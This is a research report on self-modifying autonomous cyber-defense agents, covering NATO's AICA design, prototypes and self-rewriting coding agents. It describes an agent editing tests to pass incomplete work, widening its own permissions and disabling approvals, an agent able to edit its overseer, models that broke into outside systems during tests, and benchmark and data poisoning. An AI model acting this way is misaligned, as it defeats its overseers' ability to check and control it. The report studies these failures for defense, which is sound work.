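# Agents that change their own code while disconnected and under attack: methods, risks and assurance

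## Why a disconnected defense agent might change its own code

An autonomous cyber-defense agent is a program that runs on a computer system, watches it for hostile software and acts against that software without waiting for a person's approval. Ordinary security software gets new detection rules and corrected code from its maintainers. An agent aboard a vehicle that has lost its radio link can't receive these updates, so some of the researchers who proposed such agents concluded that it would have to adapt its own code. But an agent that can rewrite its defenses can also damage them, and malware on the same computer may be able to influence how the agent rewrites them.

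The proposal came from IST-152, a North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) research group that worked from 2016 to 2019 on a design called the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA). *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2018) limits the problem to a single military platform (a vehicle, a ship or an unmanned aircraft) with one or more computers connected to its sensors and actuators. In this scenario, malware has entered at least one of those computers, or the defenders suspect that it has. Contact with the rest of the force is intermittent and sometimes impossible, because the enemy jams the radio or the platform keeps silent to avoid detection. The platform therefore cannot rely on the usual arrangement, in which sensors send data to a center where analysts find the malware and order the remedy. Soldiers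 in a vehicle have neither the skills nor the time for cyber defense, and an unmanned vehicle has no crew.

The agent's host is the platform, including its computers and networks. The control node is the remote command point, human or automated, that can direct or update the agent when a link exists.

The same situation can arise outside the military. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) restated it for self-driving cars and industrial robots, giving somewhat different reasons: there are too few human experts to defend all the systems that need it, a hijacked car may leave seconds or less to respond, and malware may forge as well as block the traffic between the host and its monitoring center.

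AICA has five functions. Sensing and world state identification gathers data about the host and the agent and compares them with known patterns of trouble. Planning and action selection draws up countermeasures and picks those that fit the agent's goals. Action execution carries out the plan and monitors its effects. Collaboration and negotiation exchanges information with other agents, the control node or a human operator. Learning uses the agent's experience to improve the other four.

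Kott and colleagues illustrate the design with a parked vehicle undergoing maintenance. Malware arrives on the maintenance equipment and copies itself into the system that pilots the vehicle. An agent there notices a port scan, a systematic probing for open network services, and alerts the agents on the other computers. When the malware breaks into the battle management system, the agent on that machine detects that a configuration file was changed outside scheduled maintenance or without authorization. The agent on the communication system then blocks all configuration changes that lack special recovery privileges, and the malware fails to take over the radio.

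In this example, the agents detect the malware because a file changed when no change was scheduled, and they contain it by refusing further changes. An agent that rewrote itself during a mission would make the kind of unscheduled change that triggers the alarm, on a host that had just locked its configuration.

### Requirements that pull against each other

Several requirements Kott and colleagues set for the agent are hard to satisfy together. The agent should learn both online and offline, and use what it learns during operation, because enemy malware evolves quickly. It must also resist compromise on a host where malware is already active. That malware can therefore tamper with much of the data the agent learns from.

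Remote correction raises a similar difficulty because it depends on a link that the design assumes will often be missing, and that malware may be able to forge. Over this link, the control node should be able to observe and direct the agent, modify its actions and even update its software. The agent should also report data on request so that the controller can judge whether the agent is still trustworthy. An agent that accepts correction needs a way to tell a real control node from a false one, and it needs to keep working when no control node is available.

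The agent may also take destructive actions, deleting or quarantining software on its own authority, within specified rules of engagement and after weighing risk against benefit. This may break the friendly host, a danger the group accepted because the alternative in combat may be death or destruction. But if learning can alter how the agent weighs risk, the rules of engagement hold only to the extent that they are kept separate from anything the learning function can change. Kott and colleagues leave open whether an agent should be able to learn different goals, and they suggest the learning function as a suitable place for ethical and legal guidelines.

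### The 2019 challenge

Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, sorted the open problems into twelve research challenges: five in engineering, five in decision-making and two in resilience. One of the engineering challenges is "autonomous self-engineering and self-assurance". They argue that agents will run on hosts that are complex, autonomous or both, and will stay in operation for varying lengths of time. Their communications with each other, the control node and human operators will sometimes be unstable. Théron and Kott conclude that agents therefore need "a capacity to autonomously adapt their code, algorithms or rules" as circumstances, threats and ways of fighting malware change.

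Losing its link gives an agent good reason to act alone, and to learn if the disconnection is long, but does not show that it also needs to change its code. A drone that reconnects after two hours can fetch a patch from the control node. The case for changing code is stronger for a vessel cut off for months and facing malware that its designers had never seen. It is also stronger when the agent itself is flawed. If malware can crash the code that the agent uses to read log files, new knowledge about the enemy will not repair that code. The strength of the case therefore depends on how long the disconnection lasts relative to how quickly the threat changes, and on whether new data could fix the problem.

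The challenge also widens AICA's original purpose, which was to hunt the adversary's malware. Kott and colleagues had distinguished AICA from the programs that competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, because those programs find and fix flaws in friendly software. An agent that engineers itself has to do some of that work as well as hunt malware.

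Théron and Kott name self-assurance but don't explain it. Their architecture lists it as one of the agent's support functions, alongside learning and stealth. Kott and colleagues' table of research challenges has eight entries for collaboration between agents but only one for self-assurance, "definition and a theory of agents' self-assurance". The term plausibly means an agent's ability to establish that it still works correctly and, after it modifies itself, that the new version does too. As of 2019, the group had not explained how an agent could do this.

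Théron and Kott reported the group's view that AICA technology would not be available for daily military use for at least 10 to 15 years, which from 2019 means 2029 to 2034. The roadmap that Kott and colleagues proposed for prototypes is shorter, at eight or nine years in three phases:

- about two years on planning, execution and resilience under attack, with the agent running on a small device;
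- about three years on adaptive learning, ending with a test in which the agent restores the host to acceptable performance, within a few attempts, after the malware has significantly changed its behavior;
- three to four years on cooperation between agents, human interaction, stealth and trustworthiness.

The agent would thus learn to adapt before anyone had worked out how to trust it. None of the phases explicitly includes an agent that changes its code.

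### What counts as self-modification

Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own code, algorithms, rules or instructions while in service. This excludes training before deployment and plans that the agent revises during an attack and then discards. In this report, a "change" is a single self-modification, proposed or installed, together with any evidence that supports it.

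An agent can change its parameters, rules, algorithm or code, in increasing order of depth. Parameters are numbers inside a fixed procedure, such as the weights of a neural network that scores the agent's possible next actions. Rules are statements that the procedure consults, such as "quarantine any process that scans the network." The algorithm is the procedure itself, so an agent that switches from matching past cases to searching for new plans changes its algorithm. Code is the program text that implements the procedure, and changing it can affect any part of the agent, including the parts that read the sensors, keep the log or enforce the rules of engagement.

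In practice, the line between changing code and learning from experience is often unclear. Kott and colleagues sketch an agent that stores past episodes, each a series of actions and observations with a score for the resulting state. Suppose the agent has just taken actions 13 and 76 and wants to reach a state worth at least 0.75. It finds a stored episode that began with 13 and 76, continued with 6 and 52, and ended at 0.83, so it carries out 6 and 52. Its code hasn't changed, but each new episode can change what it does just as a new rule would. Another of their sketches stores the experience in the weights of a neural network. The most ambitious one lets the agent learn its reward function, the measure of what counts as success. Kott and colleagues consider that approach most useful in training and warn that the added flexibility would not suit every mission. A new reward function may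 consist only of new parameters and still alter the agent's conduct more than a rewritten file parser would, so how deeply a change reaches into the code is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

Whatever its depth, a change goes through the same loop: the agent notices a need, produces a change, checks it, installs it, supervises it and, if necessary, undoes it. Suppose the malware in the parked vehicle had spread its port scan over many hours, too slowly for the agent's detector. The agent must first discover that it is missing something, perhaps because configuration files keep changing with no scan reported beforehand. It then needs a new detector, or a lower threshold for the old one. It must test the candidate on recorded traffic, in case it flags the vehicle's own navigation messages as an attack, and install it without leaving the host unguarded. Afterwards it must watch how the detector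 behaves. It must also have kept the old version somewhere the malware cannot reach, so that it can return to that version if necessary (a rollback).

AICA has parts of this loop. Its sensing function takes in data about the agent itself, and its execution function monitors the effects of the agent's actions. Kott and colleagues write that the learning component should trigger "ad hoc adaptations of the agent's internals", though they describe their account of learning as only basic. Checking a change would naturally belong to the self-assurance component, which had not yet been defined.

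### The case for preloading the agent instead

Engineers could instead train the agent offline and load it with reduced databases before the mission. Théron and Kott raise this option under another of their twelve challenges, because live learning may take more memory and processing power than the host can spare. Kott and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. The agent may learn nothing during the mission and rely on preloaded data, including a package describing the networks it has to protect. It may keep learning, without letting the results affect its behavior, to gather information about enemy malware for later use. Or it may learn in full, changing its databases, goals and policies as it operates.

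Preloading can also help the agent stay hidden, since Kott and colleagues warn that an agent that needs more memory and computing power is easier for malware to notice. It also keeps people involved where they are most useful. Kott argued in 2023 that a human who tried to intervene in the agent's split-second decisions would probably do harm, and that people shape an agent better beforehand, by setting its goals, selecting its training data and running it through test cases. Those test results apply during the mission only as long as the agent doesn't change. Kott and colleagues noted that even training on the ground changes the agent, so new methods of certification are needed. Learning during the mission creates the same problem, but with no certifier present.

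The choice is less stark if the agent has an occasional link to its supervisors. Kott pointed out that they can use the link to change the agent's goals, criteria and constraints, or to give it more examples to learn from, while it keeps running. These changes come from the control node, so the agent does not need to be able to modify itself.

The case against relying on preloading comes mainly from Kott, the chairman of IST-152. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), he imagined an army brigade in a large city, among perhaps a million connected devices per square kilometer from many makers and owners. An agent there could not depend on pre-programmed or pre-learned assumptions about the devices it met. It would have to learn their behavior during operations, from very few observations, hardly any of them labeled and some planted by the enemy. It would also have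 to do this on a small processor with little electric power, because enemy interference would cut it off from remote computing.

This shows that a preloaded agent would run into situations nobody had prepared it for. It does not show that an agent that adapted on the spot would do better, because the small processor and the planted observations make such learning unreliable. Kott conceded in 2018 that the AI of the time could not operate intelligently under such conditions.

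### What has been built

After the NATO group finished, an international working group spent 2021 building a first prototype, AICAproto21. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a self-contained demonstration made of open-source components in containers (isolated packages that each hold one program and whatever it needs to run). The prototype responded to an indication of an attack with a defensive action. Its builders concentrated on the framework, kept the range of scenarios narrow and left knowledge representation and automated reasoning to future work, so AICAproto21 had few means of devising a change to itself. Blakely and colleagues were also concerned that running several containers at once would burden a low-power host such as a drone, and wondered whether a single purpose-built program would be worth the extra effort. Self-modification would add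 to that burden, since the agent would need room to test a new version and keep the old one.

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence pursued similar aims through Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a four-year program due to end in March 2025. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the part that developed defense concepts. Its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, written in the program's last months, reports more than 100 tasks and over £20 million of research in total. Two projects had reached realistic equipment. Frazer-Nash and the firm Exalens put a "cyber first aid" agent on a drone system belonging to the government's defense laboratory. Initial field trials showed that the agent's responses integrated successfully, and further tests were planned for January. The firms BMT and ADSP were deploying a group of cooperating agents on a stand-in for the control system of a Royal Navy ship,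 which Frazer-Nash believed to be a world first for military industrial control systems. Showing that an agent's responses work on a drone is necessary, but falls far short of showing that the agent can safely improve itself there.

The program's demonstration agent followed the preloading pattern. ADSP trained agents in a simulator and transferred them to a more realistic virtual network, where an independent team evaluated them and fed the results back. In smaller studies, BMT and ADSP compared training methods and found that one of the newer ones carried over better to unseen tasks than PPO, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and reward. However, the newer methods often needed more data than PPO to retrain on a new task. These findings mildly support preloading but count against retraining aboard a vehicle, where data are scarce.

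In another ADSP study, an agent built on the language model GPT-4 defended simulated networks with no task-specific training. It won 90 percent of its runs in one simulator and 100 percent in another. In slightly altered environments, its success depended on how relevant its existing knowledge was. Kott had predicted this weakness for anything learned in advance. The model was also hosted in Microsoft's cloud, which a disconnected vehicle could not have reached.

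A halfway solution is to preload several agents and let the host switch between them. ADSP built a selector that picks one agent from a suite at every time step, using information about each. This allows some adaptation during a mission using only components that people could have tested beforehand, but it doesn't help when none of the agents suits the situation.

Frazer-Nash kept a separate strand of the program for high-risk ideas, but none of the projects it describes there has an agent that rewrites its own code. Three come close. The University of Kent worked on a "self-evolving" attack detector that would keep adding prototypes of unfamiliar traffic patterns without growing too large to explain, though its algorithm would stay fixed. BT had begun a project on distributed neural networks, modeled on the nervous systems of octopuses and comb jellies, that would reorganize and heal themselves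 while under attack. ADSP planned to have a language model write decoy scripts that imitate real network components, and refine them according to how attackers interacted with them. The plan covers only the decoys' code, not the code of the agent that deploys them.

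## What the agent can change and how it produces a change

An agent can change a single number in a detector, its detection rules, its stored plans, or its tools and permissions. It can also rewrite itself entirely, or change the procedure that decides which changes to keep. These changes are listed from least to most powerful, where power means how much of the agent's later behavior a change can affect, not how dangerous it is.

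### Six kinds of change

The agent could catch the slow port scan on the parked vehicle by lowering its detector's threshold, say from 100 probes an hour to 10, but it might then also treat a maintenance laptop as an intruder. Raising a threshold far enough disables a detector without changing its code. Changing the threshold doesn't help against an attack whose effects the detector doesn't measure.

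The agent needs a new detection rule for such an attack, perhaps one that flags any configuration file that changes within a minute of a remote login. A rule can cover a kind of attack that the designers never saw if the agent's sensors already record the evidence. It can also match legitimate traffic, and if a rule exempts some traffic from inspection, malware can use that traffic to avoid detection.

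The plan library holds the agent's responses, such as "isolate the radio computer, restore its configuration from backup, reconnect it." A new plan helps when the agent recognizes an attack but has no response that works. A faulty plan affects the host directly and may, for example, restart the navigation computer while the vehicle is moving.

A tool gives the agent an action it didn't have before, such as rewriting the firmware of a motor controller, and permissions determine which actions it may take without asking for approval. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes permissions from the sandbox, the technical boundary that confines a process. A process inside an intact sandbox can still destroy the files there if its permissions allow it, and no approval rule can stop a process that has already escaped. A new tool or permission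 can let an agent apply a remedy it knows but couldn't carry out before, but it also lets malware do more if it takes control of the agent.

These surroundings can matter as much as an agent's model. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary result from OpenAI, whose models had broken into outside systems during internal security tests in July 2026. In a later evaluation, replacing OpenAI's research setup with the scaffold and instructions of a finished product could reduce the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their assignment by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI measured this itself in only one evaluation, so the size of the reduction may differ elsewhere.

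An agent that can change its program code can repair faults in itself, such as a flaw that lets malware crash its log reader. A code change can also undo any of the safeguards already mentioned, because thresholds, rules, plans and permission checks are all code or data that code reads. A bad edit can even remove the agent's ability to edit itself, leaving it unable to reverse the change.

Finally, an agent that modifies itself needs a procedure for deciding which changes to keep. The agent might test each change on recorded traffic, require a pass mark, and use a monitor to trigger a rollback. This procedure can be faulty. If the recorded traffic contains no slow scans, a detector that misses them will pass, so the agent would benefit from adding some. But once the procedure is too lenient, it will also approve later changes that it should reject.

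Gertler and colleagues describe how modest changes of different kinds can add up to a loss of control, even if no single change looks like one. For example, an agent might edit a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then give a new tool write access, and finally disable the approval that governed the tool. They call this pattern "progressive envelope degradation" and propose to detect it by comparing a log of changes, kept where the agent can't write, with independent observations of the system's settings.

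### Choosing among prepared configurations

The simplest way to produce a change is to pick one that engineers have already prepared. Autonomic computing, which IBM began promoting in 2001, organizes this as a loop of four steps (monitor, analyze, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge about the system.

On the parked vehicle, the loop might run as follows. The monitor step collects logins, file changes and processor load. The analyze step compares them with what the system should be doing and finds that configuration files are changing outside maintenance. The plan step then selects the prepared configuration that best serves the current goals. The options are a normal configuration, one that blocks all configuration changes, and one that runs only the driving functions. The execute step switches to the selected configuration, and new readings from the monitor step show whether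 the trouble has stopped.

AICA's sensing, planning and execution functions follow nearly the same loop. ADSP's selector runs a version of this loop in which each configuration is a whole agent, and it picks one preloaded agent at every time step.

As with that selector, people can test every configuration before the mission. This soon becomes impractical if the configurations are combinations of independent switches, because 20 on-off settings give 2^20, or just over a million, combinations. The loop also can't repair a fault that all the configurations share. If all three of the vehicle's configurations use the same flawed log reader, switching between them leaves the flaw in place. Automatic repair and language models can work within the same loop, but their planning step has to create a remedy instead of selecting one.

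### Patching a program while it runs

Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, built a system called ClearView that patches Windows programs without their source code and without human help. It works in five steps:

1. ClearView watches normal runs and records invariants, which are properties of the values in memory that held every time. An invariant might be that a certain length is at least one, or that a certain instruction only ever calls one of three functions.
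2. Monitors watch for two kinds of failure: writing outside an allocated block of memory, and jumping to code that the program should not run. When they detect one, they shut the program down and record the location.
3. ClearView adds checks for the invariants near that location. When the attack recurs, the checks identify the invariants that held in normal runs and broke under attack.
4. For each of these invariants, ClearView generates patches that enforce it, for instance by correcting a value, skipping a function call or returning early from a function.
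5. It tries the patches in the running program, ranks them by whether the program still fails or crashes, and keeps the best one. It continues to watch and can withdraw a patch that later does damage.

One attack on the Firefox browser made it compute a negative length for a piece of text. The routine that copied the text interpreted this as an enormous positive number and overwrote memory, which caused Firefox to run the attacker's code. ClearView had learned from normal runs that the length was always at least one. Its patch set the length to one whenever it was below one, which kept Firefox running during the attack.

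DARPA hired the security firm Sparta to attack ClearView in February 2008. Sparta's team of eleven engineers had all of ClearView's source code, tests and documentation, and they prepared ten exploits against an old version of Firefox. ClearView blocked all ten. During the exercise, it also produced patches for seven of them that let Firefox keep running through the attack. The developers later found that small configuration changes let it patch two of the remaining three.

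ClearView uses the first three presentations of an exploit for diagnosis, so no patch can work before the fourth. Of the nine exploits it eventually patched, five took four presentations, one took five, two took six, and one, which attacked three separate flaws in succession, took twelve. According to Live Science's *Computers Get Self-Healing Software*, ClearView took about five minutes on average from the first attack to a successful patch. For comparison, Perkins and colleagues cite an average of 28 days for human maintainers to develop and distribute a fix.

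Sparta could not make ClearView patch Firefox when there was no attack, and found no legitimate page that the final patched version handled wrongly. However, the defense had one advantage, because the developers had built ClearView's invariants from twelve web pages chosen to exercise features related to known Firefox vulnerabilities, and had confined the learning to those parts of the program. An agent facing an unknown flaw would lack this guidance on where to concentrate its learning.

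Some of the other conditions would not hold on a vehicle under attack. The rules of the exercise excluded machines that were malicious from the start and sent misleading data, whereas an AICA agent shares its host with malware. ClearView also stored its invariants on a central server and issued its patches from there. A ship might carry that server on board, but the server would then need protection from the same malware. The monitors also stop the program each time they detect an attack, so flawed steering software would shut down at least three times before the first repair.

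ClearView repaired a separate program, a browser. An agent could use the same method on its own log reader, but only if the part of the agent that detects the failure and applies the patch keeps working when the log reader crashes. This is one reason to give such an agent a fixed core that it cannot alter.

### Repair on small devices

ClearView traces the values that a program's instructions read and compute, which is too much work for many embedded processors. *Automated Repair of Binary and Assembly Programs for Cooperating Embedded Devices* (Schulte, DiLorenzo and colleagues, 2013) uses a less demanding method modeled on evolution. The method starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, some that the program passes and at least one that triggers the fault. It samples which instructions the processor is executing during these tests to estimate roughly where the fault lies.

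The method then makes many variants of the program by deleting, copying or swapping instructions, and by joining the first part of one variant to the last part of another. Instructions that appear only in failing runs are ten times as likely to change as those that appear in both failing and passing runs. The method runs each variant against the tests in a simple sandbox, keeps the better ones, and repeats the cycle until a variant passes every test or time runs out.

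The method creates no new instructions, but rearranging existing machine-level ones can be effective. In one example, a program that computes powers had its two inputs the wrong way round. Swapping two instructions fixed it, and the search found this repair after 3,842 test runs. An earlier version of the method, which could only move whole statements of source code, failed in more than 1,000 attempts because no rearrangement of whole statements fixes the error.

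The method needed 86 percent less memory and 95 percent less disk space than similar repair at the source-code level. It ran on Nokia N900 phones with a 600 MHz processor and 256 megabytes of memory. Four cooperating devices were five times as efficient as one. In a trial with two phones, each sent just under 900 bytes per repair, which fits in seven text messages and which a group of vehicles could send over a poor radio link.

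The need for tests is harder to meet. An agent would have to capture the new attack as a repeatable test and carry enough other tests to notice when a repair breaks something useful. Even then, a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. In a 2015 follow-up, *Repairing COTS Router Firmware without Access to Source Code or Test Suites*, Schulte, Weimer and Forrest tried the evolutionary approach on commercial router firmware. They pointed out that embedded devices often have no way to update their factory-installed firmware, so a device that could repair itself might be useful even with a working link.

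### Patches written by language models

A language model can write instructions that the program never contained. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of a two-year contest in which seven teams built automated systems that used language models to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software. In the final, the organizers planted 63 flaws across 54 million lines of code. Together, the systems found 54 of them and patched 43, about 80 percent of those found. The patched flaws made up 68 percent of those planted, up from 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier.

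The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Some patches were one line long, and one that scored had more than 300 lines.

These totals combine seven systems, and a vehicle would probably carry one. The teams had $50,000 in credits from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to pay for language models. So the contest is evidence that such systems can often write an acceptable patch within an hour when they have large remote models and the program's source code, but it did not test whether a system can safely patch itself.

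### Agents that rewrite themselves

Computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible to obtain in practice for an agent built on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats the following cycle 80 times:

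1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection and many working offspring lower it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature, which becomes a programming task.
3. The parent carries out the task on its own code, producing a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark problems. If it can still edit code, it usually goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt 200 in all.
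5. An agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent. The system discards the others.

The language model stayed the same throughout, so every gain came from changes to the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, the system's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The system added the ability to view files by line, to replace a passage instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

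Two comparisons help explain the gains. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. When the system kept only the latest working version, one poor change made later improvements harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. Such drops are acceptable in a laboratory, but a vehicle needs a working defender at all times, so a proven version would have to keep running during any search of this kind.

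Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used a more direct search. Their agent, SICA, also edits its own code, but the version with the best result so far always writes the next one. They measured "best" by a formula that gives half the weight to the benchmark score and a quarter each to low cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

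The formula halves the result if time runs out. For an agent on a host, such a formula would probably also have to count memory, electric power and the risk that malware notices the agent, because the search can produce changes that worsen anything the formula omits.

Over 15 rounds, SICA's success rate on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems rose from 17 percent to a high of 53 percent, though it fell from 44 to 27 percent between the twelfth and thirteenth rounds. With 50 problems, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a system that always promotes the top-scoring version will sometimes promote one that scored well by chance. SICA gained little on mathematics and science questions, which the underlying model already answered well.

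SICA included an overseer, a second model that checked every 30 seconds by default whether the agent had become stuck or strayed from its task. SICA could edit the overseer's code. Benchmarks are another weak point. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes a poisoned benchmark that led SICA to give itself insecure coding instructions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on rewriting an agent being a programming task, so an agent that programs better can also modify itself better. This doesn't carry over to cyber defense, where an agent may become excellent at recognizing malware and remain poor at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by making the procedure that produces changes editable too. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed routine to turn test results into instructions about what to improve, and a hyperagent can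 rewrite that routine along with the rest of its program.

In coding, this made little difference. The hyperagents' median score over five runs rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full Polyglot set, comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine. On predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, hyperagents reached 71 percent, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at zero. A version that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand reached 59 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference from the hyperagents. Part of the rise from zero also came from learning to give answers in the required format. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that an editable procedure can replace some of the work engineers do to adapt it to each task.

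Even hyperagents, which could alter how they produced changes, could not make the most powerful kind of change in the main experiments, because the researchers fixed both the tests and the rule for choosing parents. The researchers tried letting the agents edit that rule only in preliminary work.

### Getting more from each failure

The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each change on an agent's record of failure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that existing systems usually look at one failed task at a time, which makes it hard to distinguish a real weakness from an accident. Their system can also have the agent compare its own attempts at different tasks, so that a recurring mistake stands out, or compare its attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task, which may reveal what the first agent lacked.

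Liu and colleagues compared the Mendel Gödel Machine with HGM, an earlier system of the same family, giving each 200 test runs and 24 self-modifications. On 60 SWE-bench Verified problems, both started at 68.3 percent; HGM reached 73.3 percent and the Mendel Gödel Machine 78.3 percent. On 60 Polyglot problems, both started at 50.8 percent; HGM reached 77.9 percent and the Mendel Gödel Machine 93.2 percent. Removing either of the new system's comparisons lowered its Polyglot score by at least 13 points. Liu and colleagues caution that they could do only a few independent runs, and that the models' training data may have included some of the public benchmark material.

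The Mendel Gödel Machine's advantage depends on comparing past failures, so it may do no better than its predecessors when there are few. A defense agent on a single vehicle might meet only a handful of attacks during a mission, and it would have no second lineage of agents to learn from unless other vehicles shared theirs.

The security-testing agents in *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) have much less history to learn from. They revise their own scaffolds while working on a single target, using only their failed attempts at that target. Because computers under attack often return little or misleading information, a separate step first turns the record of each attempt into a diagnosis. The system then edits up to four parts of the scaffold: the overall strategy, the rules for using the environment, the filtering of what the agent sees, and a library of skills. It creates several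 variants at a time and drops any edit that fails a basic check.

Across three benchmarks and four models, this solved 13.6 percentage points more tasks on average than giving the unchanged agent 16 attempts. The comparison is fair because the evolving agents had about as many attempts. Of these results, this one is closest to a defense agent's setting, because the changes happen during the task and in a hostile environment. But an attacker in a test knows when it has succeeded, whereas a defender that sees no malware activity after a repair can't tell whether the malware is gone or still present but undetected.

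*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, counts an agent as self-evolving only if it retains and reuses its updates, and if a comparison with the earlier version under similar conditions shows an improvement. A laboratory can make that comparison by rerunning the same 60 problems, but conditions rarely repeat on a host under attack, so the agent would have to compare the versions on recorded attacks.

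### Where these systems ran

| System | Described by | Where it ran | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearView | Perkins and colleagues | Networked computers with a central server | 4 to 12 attacks before a successful patch |
| Evolutionary repair | Schulte and colleagues | Nokia N900 phones | Just under 900 bytes sent per phone per repair |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Sandboxes, with models reached through their providers | About two weeks for 80 versions |
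| SICA | Robeyns and colleagues | Models reached through their providers | About $7,000 for 15 rounds |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Liu and colleagues | Isolated containers on a machine with eight H100 processors | 40 to 96 hours for 24 self-modifications |

None of the self-rewriting agents ran on a machine that it had to defend. Liu and colleagues kept theirs in containers with no network access and gave them only read access to the surrounding file system. They warn that any use outside such a sandbox needs a new safety review. The sandbox protects outside systems from the agent, but a defense agent has to write to the system around it and needs protection from malware there. An agent could still build and test new versions of itself in an isolated container on the host, but that isolation depends on the host's operating system, which the malware may control.

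### Whether the models fit on the host

Prepared configurations need little computing power, and the phone experiments showed that evolutionary repair can run on a weak processor. Language models are harder to run on such hardware. Robeyns and colleagues found in 2025 that much smaller models could run their basic agent, but that improving the agent required powerful ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used commercial models on remote servers, which a disconnected host can't reach.

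The Mendel Gödel Machine weakens this objection. It ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, on eight data-center processors. At two bytes per parameter, the model occupies about 70 gigabytes. Compressing it to four bits per parameter would reduce this to about 17.5 gigabytes, plus working memory. A ship or a large vehicle could carry a computer with that much memory, but a small, low-power drone would have more trouble.

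Storing a model is also much easier than running a long search with it. On those eight processors, which together draw several kilowatts, the Mendel Gödel Machine took between 1.7 and 4 hours per self-modification, including testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged about four hours per version. Onboard hardware would be slower. At that pace, a vessel cut off for months could run a search, but a drone out of contact for two hours could write one patch at most.

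Engineers could instead run the search before departure and install the result. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave their best evolved agent a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19 percent for the original agent with the same model. With o3-mini, a cheaper model, the score rose only from 23 to 33 percent. A scaffold evolved with a large model on shore may therefore help a smaller model at sea, though less than it helped the large one.

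A newer model may improve an agent more than a better scaffold would. The 35-billion-parameter model solved 68.3 percent of its SWE-bench problems in 2026 before any self-modification, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50 percent in 2025 after modifying itself. The two tests used different numbers of problems and different starting scaffolds, so the comparison is rough. Still, a host that reconnects even briefly might gain more from downloading a new model than from weeks of rewriting its own code. For a flaw that can't wait for the next connection, a narrow repair like ClearView's is faster and uses fewer resources than an open-ended search.

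## How malware can steer the agent's changes

A defense agent on an infected vehicle, unlike ClearView in Sparta's exercise, may have to learn from data that malware has planted. Suppose the malware can run programs, send messages on the internal network and write ordinary files, but can't tamper with the agent's code or any language model inside it. It can still influence how the agent changes itself, because it controls part of what the agent observes and learns from, and possibly part of what the agent tests itself against. Poisoning means feeding an agent inputs chosen so that its learning or repair process produces a harmful change.

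The malware on the parked vehicle might try to stop the agent from inspecting one type of message, such as status reports from the tire sensors. It first sends thousands of harmless tire reports with slightly odd contents. The agent's detector flags them, and when the agent reviews its record, it concludes that the detector raises too many false alarms. It proposes a rule that exempts tire reports from inspection. To check the rule, it replays recent traffic, including the planted reports. The new version raises fewer false alarms and misses no known attack, so the agent installs the rule. A week later, the malware hides its commands in tire reports, which the agent no longer inspects.

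Every step of the agent's procedure worked as its designers intended, but the attack could have failed at any of them. The planted reports had to reach the agent's record, the agent had to identify the detector as the fault, it had to propose the change that the malware could exploit, the change had to pass the test, and the agent had to be using the rule when the commands arrived. Real poisoning attempts often fail at one of these points.

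### Teaching a defender the wrong rule

Researchers studied this problem two decades ago in programs that generate signatures for worms, malware that copies itself from machine to machine. A signature is a pattern of bytes that appears in a worm's traffic and rarely elsewhere, and network filters use it to stop the worm. Several groups built these programs because worms can spread faster than people can write signatures. Polygraph, a generator from 2005, targeted polymorphic worms, which scramble most of their bytes in every copy. A few bytes usually have to stay the same for the break-in to work, and Polygraph searched for them by comparing suspicious traffic with harmless traffic.

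Polygraph's designers reported that it still worked when 80 percent of the suspicious pool was harmless traffic included by mistake. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed that this tolerance disappears when an attacker chooses the harmless traffic. In their simulations, each copy of the worm traveled with a decoy that resembled it but lacked the essential bytes. Each decoy shared more unusual strings with its own copy than two copies shared with each other. Polygraph therefore tended to group each copy with its decoy and generate a signature for a pair that would never recur.

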